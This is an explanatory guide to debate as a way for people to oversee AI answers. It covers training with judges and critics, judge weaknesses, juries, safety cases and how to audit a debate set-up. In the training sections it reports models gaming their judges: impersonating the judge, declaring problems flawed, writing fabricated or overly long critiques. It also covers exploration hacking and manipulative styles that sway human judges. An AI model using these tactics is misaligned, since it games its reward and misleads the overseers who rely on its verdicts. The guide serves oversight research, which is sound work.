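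A model can learn to exploit a loophole in a judge only if it happens to produce answers that benefit from it during training. In one set of experiments in the review, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) used a judge rigged to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One model began exploiting this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. Another produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole.

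### Training with and without a critic

Early work on debate training used the same kind of reading-comprehension questions as the experiments with hidden stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts as the judge, partly because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. But the researchers assigned each debater one of two answers to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model would give on its own.

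Two years later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics, using a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

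Each debate had three steps:

1. The proposer wrote a solution. Its private reasoning stayed hidden from the critic and the judge.
2. The critic, which was the same model with a different prompt, wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.

The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. If six of the eight votes were for the solution, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved the model in both roles. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained one model with the judge but no critic, and another with the true answers as the reward. Otherwise, they used the true answers only to measure results.

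| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

True answers beat the judge alone by 4.7 points, and the critic closed 2.1 points of that gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The percentage makes a small gain sound large. It is also uncertain, because it comes from three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true answers.

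The results after the peak matter more, because an overseer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, the reward, which was the only number such an overseer could see, kept rising while accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

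MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. For example, if 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. If the proposer then learns to get 24 of the 30 wrong ones accepted, the MCC drops to 0.14, although the share of accepted solutions rises from 69% to 87%. The judge's MCC declined steadily in training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

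Without a critic, the proposer began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

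Such tricks spread easily because one trick can work on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gains in persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than the gains in mathematics. A few exploitable problems in a training set could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking.

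### A weaker judge and a third turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They also tried adding a third turn, a rebuttal in which the proposer answers the critic. The weakened judge performed best with all three turns, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither critique nor rebuttal. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge with only a critique. The rebuttal made no difference for the normal judge.

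The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weak judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and counter-accusations. Still, the judge checked the mathematics more closely after a rebuttal, so the extra turn helped even though neither debater argued well.

### Critics that exploit the judge

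The critic's reward also comes from the judge, so training can reward the critic for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' first attempts, critiques grew much longer during training until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. This is judge hacking in the opposite direction, since the judge rejects good solutions instead of accepting bad ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the designer restricts the debaters.

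To keep the debate balanced, they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward for going over. All three limits worked, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle but valid objection, such as an error in a long proof that may take a page to describe.

Telling the critic to be honest did not keep it from disputing correct solutions. Its usual prompt told it to confirm them, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and picked at ambiguities in the wording of problems, just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. It may also have had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. In a separate test that used true answers as the reward, the model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones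 but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, ran a similar experiment in which critics did exploit the judge. Copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Training with a critic raised the proposer's accuracy more than training without one, but less than training with true answers as the reward. In the four-turn version, however, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer in its first turn and attacked only in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

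The proposer kept improving under such a bad judge because the training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced the ones that scored above average. If the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and half the attempts are right, the average reward is 0.125. Right solutions then average 0.075 above that and wrong ones 0.075 below. The proposer keeps learning until the critic wins every debate, which makes all the rewards equal. An overseer who only wants a better proposer might accept such a judge, but one who also wants to rely on its verdicts could not, because the judge in this example rejects four out of five right solutions.

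Several differences could explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other. Kenton and colleagues point to task difficulty. Qwen could already solve most of Wells and colleagues' problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited each response to 768 tokens, to handicap it. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to report, so it can increase its reward only by raising spurious objections. The token limit also allowed critiques several times longer than Kenton and colleagues did. A weak judge made the problem worse but wasn't the only cause, since the same tactics also appeared, though more slowly, when Qwen itself was the judge.

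Wells and colleagues mostly blame the rules. The critic gains only when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is right, and it speaks last. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. However, the critic had the same incentive and also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so these rules don't always lead to a collapse. Wells and colleagues call their results "signs-of-life" because they ran each set-up only once and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the version without a critic.

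### Whether the critic needs training

A cheaper way to study these incentives is to sample many responses and select the ones that the judge prefers. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored every pair. If the judge's scores rank N solutions from 1 (worst) to N (best), and a program draws n of them at random and keeps the best, the solution with rank k comes out on top with probability

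(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

If a proposer has 50 equally likely solutions, drawing ten independently and keeping the one the judge rates highest selects the judge's overall favourite 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Increasing the number of draws simulates stronger training of the proposer. Drawing several critiques and keeping the one that is worst for the proposer simulates training of the critic.

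On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, even with randomly chosen critiques. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on the programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

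The benefit of an unselected critic seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a frozen critic did no better than having none. Much of the difference is probably due to the methods, because selection can only favour solutions that the model already sometimes writes. Over many steps of real training, a proposer can develop new ways to get past a critic that never changes, and can reuse a trick on other problems. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. Their main set contained only 28 problems, the debaters couldn't reason privately before speaking, and the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. A fixed critic is sensible to try first, but it will probably become less effective as training continues.

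### Systematic errors and juries

Word limits deal with one known weakness, but a judge may have others that nobody has noticed. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris (2026) analyses systematic errors by the judge. Debaters can steer the argument towards a subject on which the judge is consistently wrong. Asking the judge again doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake each time.

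A low error rate does little to protect a judge from a dishonest debater who can choose which claim the debate ends on. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of claims. If the debater can choose from 100 unrelated claims, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. The judge would still be 99% accurate on randomly chosen claims, so testing it on those would not reveal the problem.

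Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If five jurors each have an independent 1% of blind spots and decide by majority, the chance that the debater can find a claim that fools the jury falls from 63% to about 0.1%. If all five share the same blind spots, the chance stays at 63%. Voudouris warns that a jury with shared biases can even amplify an error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* similarly found that the panels of Claude copies with a shared false belief kept the majority's mistake.

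Training against a jury of AI models has gone badly too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model earned a reward only when it satisfied all three judges on a panel. The panel accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards, while the model's accuracy didn't change. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before and 85% afterwards.

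*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also describes a more successful defence, in which the judge must commit to its own answer before giving a verdict. The judge then accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers, even when it could see the model's solution. This defence works if the judge can solve the problem itself, but an overseer needs debate least for such problems.

Human judges have exploitable habits as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its case, adding jargon or slipping in logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to establish which styles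 worked, and it included only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. But nobody had trained these debaters on human verdicts, and a model with that training could look for much more effective tactics.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does safety research inside the company that built it. The argument depends on four claims:

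1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by switching to any other strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Kenton and colleagues offer some evidence on the first claim. They matched proposers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, and neither role was clearly improving after about 40% of the run. This shows that the model had stopped finding better strategies, but better ones may still exist.

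A model might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues list a guarantee against this among the key assumptions in their summary of the sketch. The model that left its answers unboxed only 5 times in 76,800 attempts illustrates this risk, since a model that almost never tries honest research in some area will not learn to do it there either. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test by prompting the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the prompt, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. But a prompt is much easier to override than a goal acquired in training, and they left the harder test of overriding such a goal for later.

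The second claim is further from being established. With debate, the mathematics model still got about a quarter of new problems wrong, and nobody has derived a limit on its errors from the rules of the debate. Deriving one would require solving the obfuscated arguments problem and getting human judgements without exploitable systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the theory behind such safety cases, treats avoiding these errors as a separate requirement from handling random noise, which a system can overcome by asking people more often.

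The training experiments don't address the third claim, because they end when training does. The fourth claim depends mainly on where the company uses the system. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to low-stakes work, in which no single mistake is disastrous and further training can correct a pattern of errors. UK AISI's alignment team says in its research agenda that it is "currently far from" being able to make safety cases of this kind.

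## Setting up a debate, reaching a decision and testing the result

Nobody can yet make a safety case based on debate, but an overseer can measure whether a debate among existing models catches more errors than a cheaper check. The work goes in this order:

1. Define what counts as an error.
2. Label a sample of answers as right or wrong.
3. Measure the cheap baselines on part of that sample.
4. Choose a format.
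5. Fix the decision rule, including which cases go to a person.
6. Test the whole set-up on labelled answers that played no part in steps 3 to 5.
7. Keep checking samples after adoption.

It is tempting to start with the format, but without the first three steps nobody can tell whether the format helped.

### Defining errors and labelling a sample

The definition has to cover borderline cases before anyone sees results. In the bottle problem, 12,027 is wrong, but "roughly 12,300" could be judged either way. A solution with two slips that cancel out and give 12,312 would pass a check on final answers but fail a check on reasoning. Serious errors may also need a separate count, since one software patch that deletes customer records does more harm than ten with misleading comments.

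Two people should label some of the answers independently. If they often disagree, the definition needs more work. Bad labels can make a good judge look terrible, as happened with the faulty BigCodeBench tasks.

Labels showing which answers are correct are hardest to get where oversight is most needed, because the overseer can't easily tell right from wrong. Evaluators can still label a few hundred answers by slower methods, such as having a specialist spend a day on each, running extra software tests, or using old cases whose outcomes are now known. They should sample the answers at random from real work, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

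### Cheap baselines and other people's settings

The checks that take little compute are to accept every answer, ask one judge about each answer, have the model revise its own answer, or take a vote among independent answers. For each check, the overseer records the share of wrong answers accepted, the share of right answers rejected and the tokens used. One of these checks may be good enough. If not, the overseer can use the remaining errors to choose a debate format. For example, more rounds among the same models are unlikely to fix errors they all make.

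Published benchmark results are a poor substitute for this measurement, as *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) showed with GPT-3.5 on seven benchmarks. Debate didn't reliably beat a vote over one model's repeated answers, but the results depended heavily on the settings. One method, in which a second debater opposed the first, came last on medical exam questions. It came first when the researchers told that debater to agree 90% of the time. Strong disagreement worked better on deliberately counter-intuitive arithmetic.

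Smit and colleagues also chose settings on some benchmarks and tested them on others. With those settings, a single model beat two of the three debate methods on the non-medical benchmarks. The agreement setting that worked best for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4, but not for Mixtral 8x7B. Those scores are now dated, but newer results are also mixed. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a plain exchange of answers beat a single model on most datasets, while two more elaborate methods often did badly with weaker debaters such as Llama 3.1 8B.

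### Choosing among the four formats

| Format | Needs | Costs | Misses | Prefer it when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel | Models of similar accuracy with different errors; answers that a program can compare | One answer per model | Errors that the models share | Answers are short and the overseer mainly wants to know where to look |
| Iterative | Models that know different things; saved first answers | Each debater reads the others in every round | Right answers that debaters give up; disagreements that disappear | A mixed team beats both a vote and self-correction on the labelled sample |
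| Anti-conformity | Debaters that are usually right when they disagree with others | As for iterative mode, but often only one round | Mistakes that a debater can't find in its own work | Debaters in the test give up more right answers than wrong ones |
| Adversarial | A critic that beats the judge; a judge that checks objections | One critique and one verdict per answer, more with rebuttals | Errors that the critic overlooks or can't locate | Answers are long, or the overseer needs a reason for each rejection |

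Parallel mode and a single critique followed by a judge's decision are sensible to try first, because they take little compute and the longer versions often add nothing.

The overseer should record each debate's models, prompts, speaking order, number of rounds, method of extracting answers and decision rule. Motger and colleagues propose turning their survey's categories into a specification that a program can run, which would make it easier to repeat a debate exactly.

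### What extra debaters and rounds cost

*Free-MAD* quotes a general estimate of the tokens that a debate uses:

O(NR²V + N²RV + NR|q|)

N is the number of debaters, R the number of rounds after the first answers, V the maximum length of a response and |q| the length of the question, both in tokens. The O means that the amount of processing grows in proportion to the expression. The R² appears because histories get longer every round, and the N² because each debater processes everyone else's responses. The last term covers rereading the question.

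With responses of 500 tokens and a question of 200, the terms come to:

| Term | 3 debaters, 1 round | 6 debaters, 3 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing histories | 1,500 | 27,000 |
| Other debaters' responses | 4,500 | 54,000 |
| The question | 600 | 3,600 |
| Total | 6,600 | 84,600 |

Doubling the debaters and tripling the rounds makes the debate use about 13 times as many tokens. If the question is a 20,000-token transcript, the total rises about sevenfold, from 66,000 to 441,000 tokens, and most of those tokens come from rereading the transcript.

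The totals are useful for comparing set-ups but not for predicting actual token use. *GroupDebate* (2024) derives the same formula in different notation and measures token use with GPT-3.5. With four debaters, going from one round to four multiplied token use by 17 to 29, compared with about six under the formula. In the paper's first round, debaters answer independently and have no other answers to read, which probably explains the gap.

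In the same experiments, three debaters over five rounds raised accuracy on arithmetic from 50% to 98%, but used 101 times as many tokens as a single answer. An overseer could have used the same number of tokens to take a vote among about a hundred answers. Splitting the debaters into small groups that exchange only summaries cut token use by up to 51.7%.

Papers also count tokens differently. In its own measurements, *Free-MAD* counts only the tokens that debaters write. By that count, six debaters over three rounds use only four times as many tokens as three debaters over one round, because it excludes the tokens they read.

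### Vote or consensus

A debate can end with a vote or continue until enough debaters agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three levels of consensus (more than half, more than two thirds, and everyone). Three copies of Llama 3 8B debated in different expert roles.

| Task | One model, step by step | Voting rules, average | Consensus rules, average |
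| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

(Reading comprehension uses an F1 score and the others accuracy. The voting average leaves out approval voting.)

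Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks, where it leads by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, where it leads by 13.2. The reasoning average is misleading because it combines leads of 26.4, 13.1 and 0.2 points, so "reasoning" is too broad a category for choosing a decision rule. The gaps on MMLU and GPQA are no bigger than the variation between runs. The debates also differed in length as well as decision rule, because debaters had to talk for three rounds before they could vote. Voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus took 1.42.

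Some of the reading questions have no answer in the passage. Consensus did better than voting on those, especially when the decision had to be unanimous, but worse on questions that had an answer. An overseer who worries more about invented answers than missing ones may therefore prefer consensus.

Approval voting, in which debaters can vote for as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases. The debaters often voted for every answer.

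The same experiments support keeping the first answers independent. On StrategyQA, having every debater write its own draft first raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Letting debaters see only the solutions from the previous round, with no other discussion, raised it by 7.4 points. Adding debaters helped slightly and adding rounds hurt slightly.

### Weighting votes by confidence

In *ReConcile* (2023), each debater states its confidence, and a program gives more weight to the votes of more confident debaters. Under the prompts printed in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), each debater gives its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which the other debaters see in the next round. In the simplest version, the program adds up the confidence scores for each answer. *BAMO at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024) used this method on brain-teasers. It used three models of similar accuracy because a much weaker model's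 confidence could mislead the others.

Suppose one debater correctly answers 12,312 with confidence 0.95, and two others answer 12,027 with confidence 0.9 each. If votes are weighted by confidence, the wrong answer wins by 1.80 to 0.95, as it would in a plain vote. The correct answer would win only if the other two debaters' confidence averaged less than 0.475, and models rarely report confidence that low. *ReConcile* therefore rescales the confidence scores before voting, and reports that raw confidence works less well as a weight.

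The labelled sample can show what a stated confidence is worth. Perhaps answers given with 0.95 are right 80% of the time, and answers given with 0.9 only 55%. Adding these corrected figures still favours 12,027, by 1.10 to 0.80, because a debater that is barely better than a coin toss still gets more than half a vote. If only two answers are possible and the debaters' errors are independent, the right weight for a debater that is correct with probability p is

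log(p / (1 − p))

This gives the confident debater a weight of 1.39 and each of the others 0.20, so the confident debater's answer, 12,312, wins by 1.39 to 0.40. If the two debaters who agree tend to make the same errors, even these weights count their answer too heavily. The correction also has to be redone for each model and kind of task, so an overseer without enough labels for that should use a plain vote.

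### When to stop

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, propose ending debates when the results settle down. Panels of seven copies of a model judge a whole set of questions, and after each round a program does the following:

1. It counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question.
2. It fits a smooth distribution to those counts, using a mixture of two curves so that it can have one peak near zero and another near seven.
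3. It finds the largest gap between this round's cumulative distribution and the last round's, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. It stops all the debates once the gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

Counting the judges who are right requires knowing the right answers, so an overseer can't use the rule to decide when to stop on new questions, only to pick a number of rounds from the labelled sample. The benefit is also small. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule ran for four to eight rounds and beat a fixed three rounds by at most 0.6 points on six benchmarks, well within the margin of error. The rule uses fewer rounds, as Hu and colleagues say, only in comparison with their ten-round maximum.

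Their more useful finding is that, on a benchmark for judging pairs of responses, most panels had either all seven judges right or all seven wrong by round 2. A stable result means that the judges have stopped changing their answers, which may be wrong. One or two rounds is a reasonable default, stopping earlier if no judge changes its answer.

### When a reviewer may overrule an answer

A reviewer that can correct wrong answers can also make right answers wrong. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had one model pick a policy from seven options and a second copy of the model review the choice. The model had to pick the policy that was best for everyone among those that met a protected party's minimum requirement. Ali kept the reviewer's recommendations the same and changed only how much power they had.

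Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original. Under an "evidence gate", it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original broke the requirement and the replacement met it. A program checked the figures.

With both models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B, reviewers with broad authority replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. The gate kept all 96 and was just as good at turning violations into the best choice. However, it also blocks improvements to choices that meet the requirement but aren't the best. This made little difference here, because the reviewers found the best option in only 2 of 96 such cases with one model and 6 of 96 with the other.

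It cost much more on a second set of tasks, about choosing projects within a budget. There, Qwen's gate saved 59.4 points of accuracy on correct choices and lost 51.0 on improvable ones. Leaving violations aside, the gate pays off if the share of correct choices, π, satisfies

59.4π > 51.0(1 − π)

which means π above 46%. For Mistral the threshold was 68%. These were small models choosing from artificial tables, so the thresholds won't carry over, but an overseer can do the same calculation with a labelled sample.

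In the bottle problem, if a reviewer identifies 24 × 36 = 844 as an error, a program can safely correct it because a calculator can confirm the mistake. If the reviewer says only that the total "seems low", that is a reason to check the answer again, but not enough to change it.

Kaesberg and colleagues found that models were less likely to challenge a final answer after reading the discussion that led to it, with the rate of challenges falling by 60% on StrategyQA. A reviewer meant to provide a fresh check should therefore see the answer without the debate. Replacing challenged answers didn't improve accuracy, which is a reason to treat a challenge as a request to check the answer rather than replace it.

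### Sending cases to a person

Models can't be relied on to pass cases to someone else. Ali gave two reviewer models, Mistral and Qwen, the explicit options of keeping an answer, replacing it or passing it on, and neither passed on any case in 288 reviews. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices. Qwen kept all 48, but it also kept 19 of 48 violations.

A program should make the referral instead. It can send a case to a person when:

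- the models' first answers differ;
- the critic objects but the judge approves the answer anyway;
- a debater changes its answer without naming an error;
- a debater's corrected confidence is low.

If these rules produce too many cases, the labelled sample shows which of them find the most errors per hour of a person's time.

Agreement between models doesn't show that an answer is correct, because models share errors. Debate makes agreement even less informative by removing disagreements that would have shown where to look for mistakes. The program should therefore compare the answers the models gave before the debate, and a person should also check a random sample of the cases where all the models agree.

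Suppose three models agree on 850 of 1,000 answers. A person checks 100 of the 850 and finds five wrong. The best estimate is that about 43 of the 850 are wrong, but with a sample this small the true number could be from about 18 to 95. Even if all 100 had been right, up to about 25 of the 850 (3%) could still be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations, but not for changes to a hospital's dosing software.

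### Testing the critic before using it

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on a critic, based on the two conditions that separated their successful pairings from the others. On the labelled sample, it could go like this:

1. Show the judge each question and answer with no arguments, and record its verdict.
2. Show the critic the same material, and record whether it accepts the answer.
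3. Compare how many wrong answers each accepts and how many right answers each rejects. If the critic is no better than the judge, look for another critic or do without one.
4. Give the judge the critiques and record its new verdicts.
5. Give the judge some false critiques too, such as an objection to a correct line, and see whether it dismisses them.

The last step is an addition to their audit. They used 51 to 89 explanations in each group to estimate how often judges check objections, with a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. That is precise enough to detect when a judge has nearly stopped checking, but not when it checks slightly less often.

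### A worked audit

In this example with invented numbers, an overseer has 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. The judge alone accepts 60 of the wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Adding a critic lowers the rate to 22%, or 44 wrong answers accepted. The critic also raises some bad objections, so the judge now rejects 7% of the right answers instead of 5%.

A person spends ten minutes on every rejected answer. The question and answer together take 1,500 tokens, and each critique or verdict takes 500. The last column is explained below the table.

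| | Judge alone | Judge with critic | Stricter judge, no critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 44 | 49 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 140 | 156 | 151 |
| Right answers rejected (false alarms) | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| Answers for a person to review | 180 | 212 | 207 |
| Reviewer time | 30 hours | 35.3 hours | 34.5 hours |
| Tokens | 2.0 million | 4.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

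The critic catches 16 more errors but requires 5.3 more hours of review and 2.5 million more tokens, which is 20 minutes and about 156,000 tokens per extra error. If the reviewer instead spent those 5.3 hours checking 32 random answers that the lone judge had accepted, they would find two or three errors.

Part of the critic's gain comes from rejecting more of both right and wrong answers. The last column shows a lone judge with the same sensitivity (d′) as before, but strict enough to reject 7% of right answers. It catches 151 errors, so a stricter judge could have made 11 of the critic's 16 extra catches alone. If false alarms had stayed at 5% with the critic, all 16 would have been a real improvement. An overseer who counted only false acceptances couldn't tell these two cases apart.

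### How many labelled answers the test needs

Only wrong answers provide information about false acceptance, so the number of wrong answers in the sample is what counts. The overseer should run both set-ups on the same answers and look at the verdicts that change. Let Δ be the difference to detect, here 0.08, and d the share of wrong answers on which the two set-ups give different verdicts. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers needed is about

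n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

If the critic fixes 10% of the verdicts on wrong answers and spoils 2%, d is 0.12 and n is about 145. If it fixes 14% and spoils 6%, the net change is the same, but n rises to about 243. Testing the two set-ups on separate answers would take about 470 wrong answers for each.

If 20% of answers are wrong, finding 145 to 243 wrong ones requires labelling roughly 725 to 1,215 answers for the final test alone. Detecting the rise in false alarms from 5% to 7% requires about 780 right answers, if the critic causes new false alarms on 3% of them and removes old ones on 1%. A sample of 1,000 is therefore about the right size for the worked audit, while a sample of 100 would be close to useless because it would include only about 20 wrong answers.

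Elasky and colleagues' results illustrate the same limits. They could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 5 points in macro-F1 with up to 976 programming problems. On 120 logic puzzles, they measured a gain of 14 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 23.

Random sampling requires a lot of labelling when errors are rare. If only 2% of answers are wrong, the overseer has to label more than 7,000 to find 145 wrong ones. The overseer can add known errors from past incidents, using them only to estimate the false acceptance rate. That estimate may be too low, because these are errors that somebody was able to find.

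### Checking after adoption

A test result applies only to the models, prompts and kind of work tested. The overseer should rerun the saved sample whenever a model or prompt changes, including when a provider updates a model under the same name. A new kind of work needs fresh labels, because a critic that finds arithmetic errors well may be no help with contracts.

One way to test the results is to have a reviewer check 50 accepted answers each week. With the critic in the worked audit, 5.6% of accepted answers are wrong, so the reviewer should find about three errors a week. If the error rate hadn't changed, the reviewer would find seven or more in only about one week in fifty, so seven errors is a reasonable threshold for stopping to investigate. If the error rate doubled, the reviewer would still reach that threshold in only about one week in three, so an overseer who needs to detect the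 change sooner has to check more answers.

Verdicts that also serve as a training reward need more frequent checks, since the model can learn to exploit the judge.
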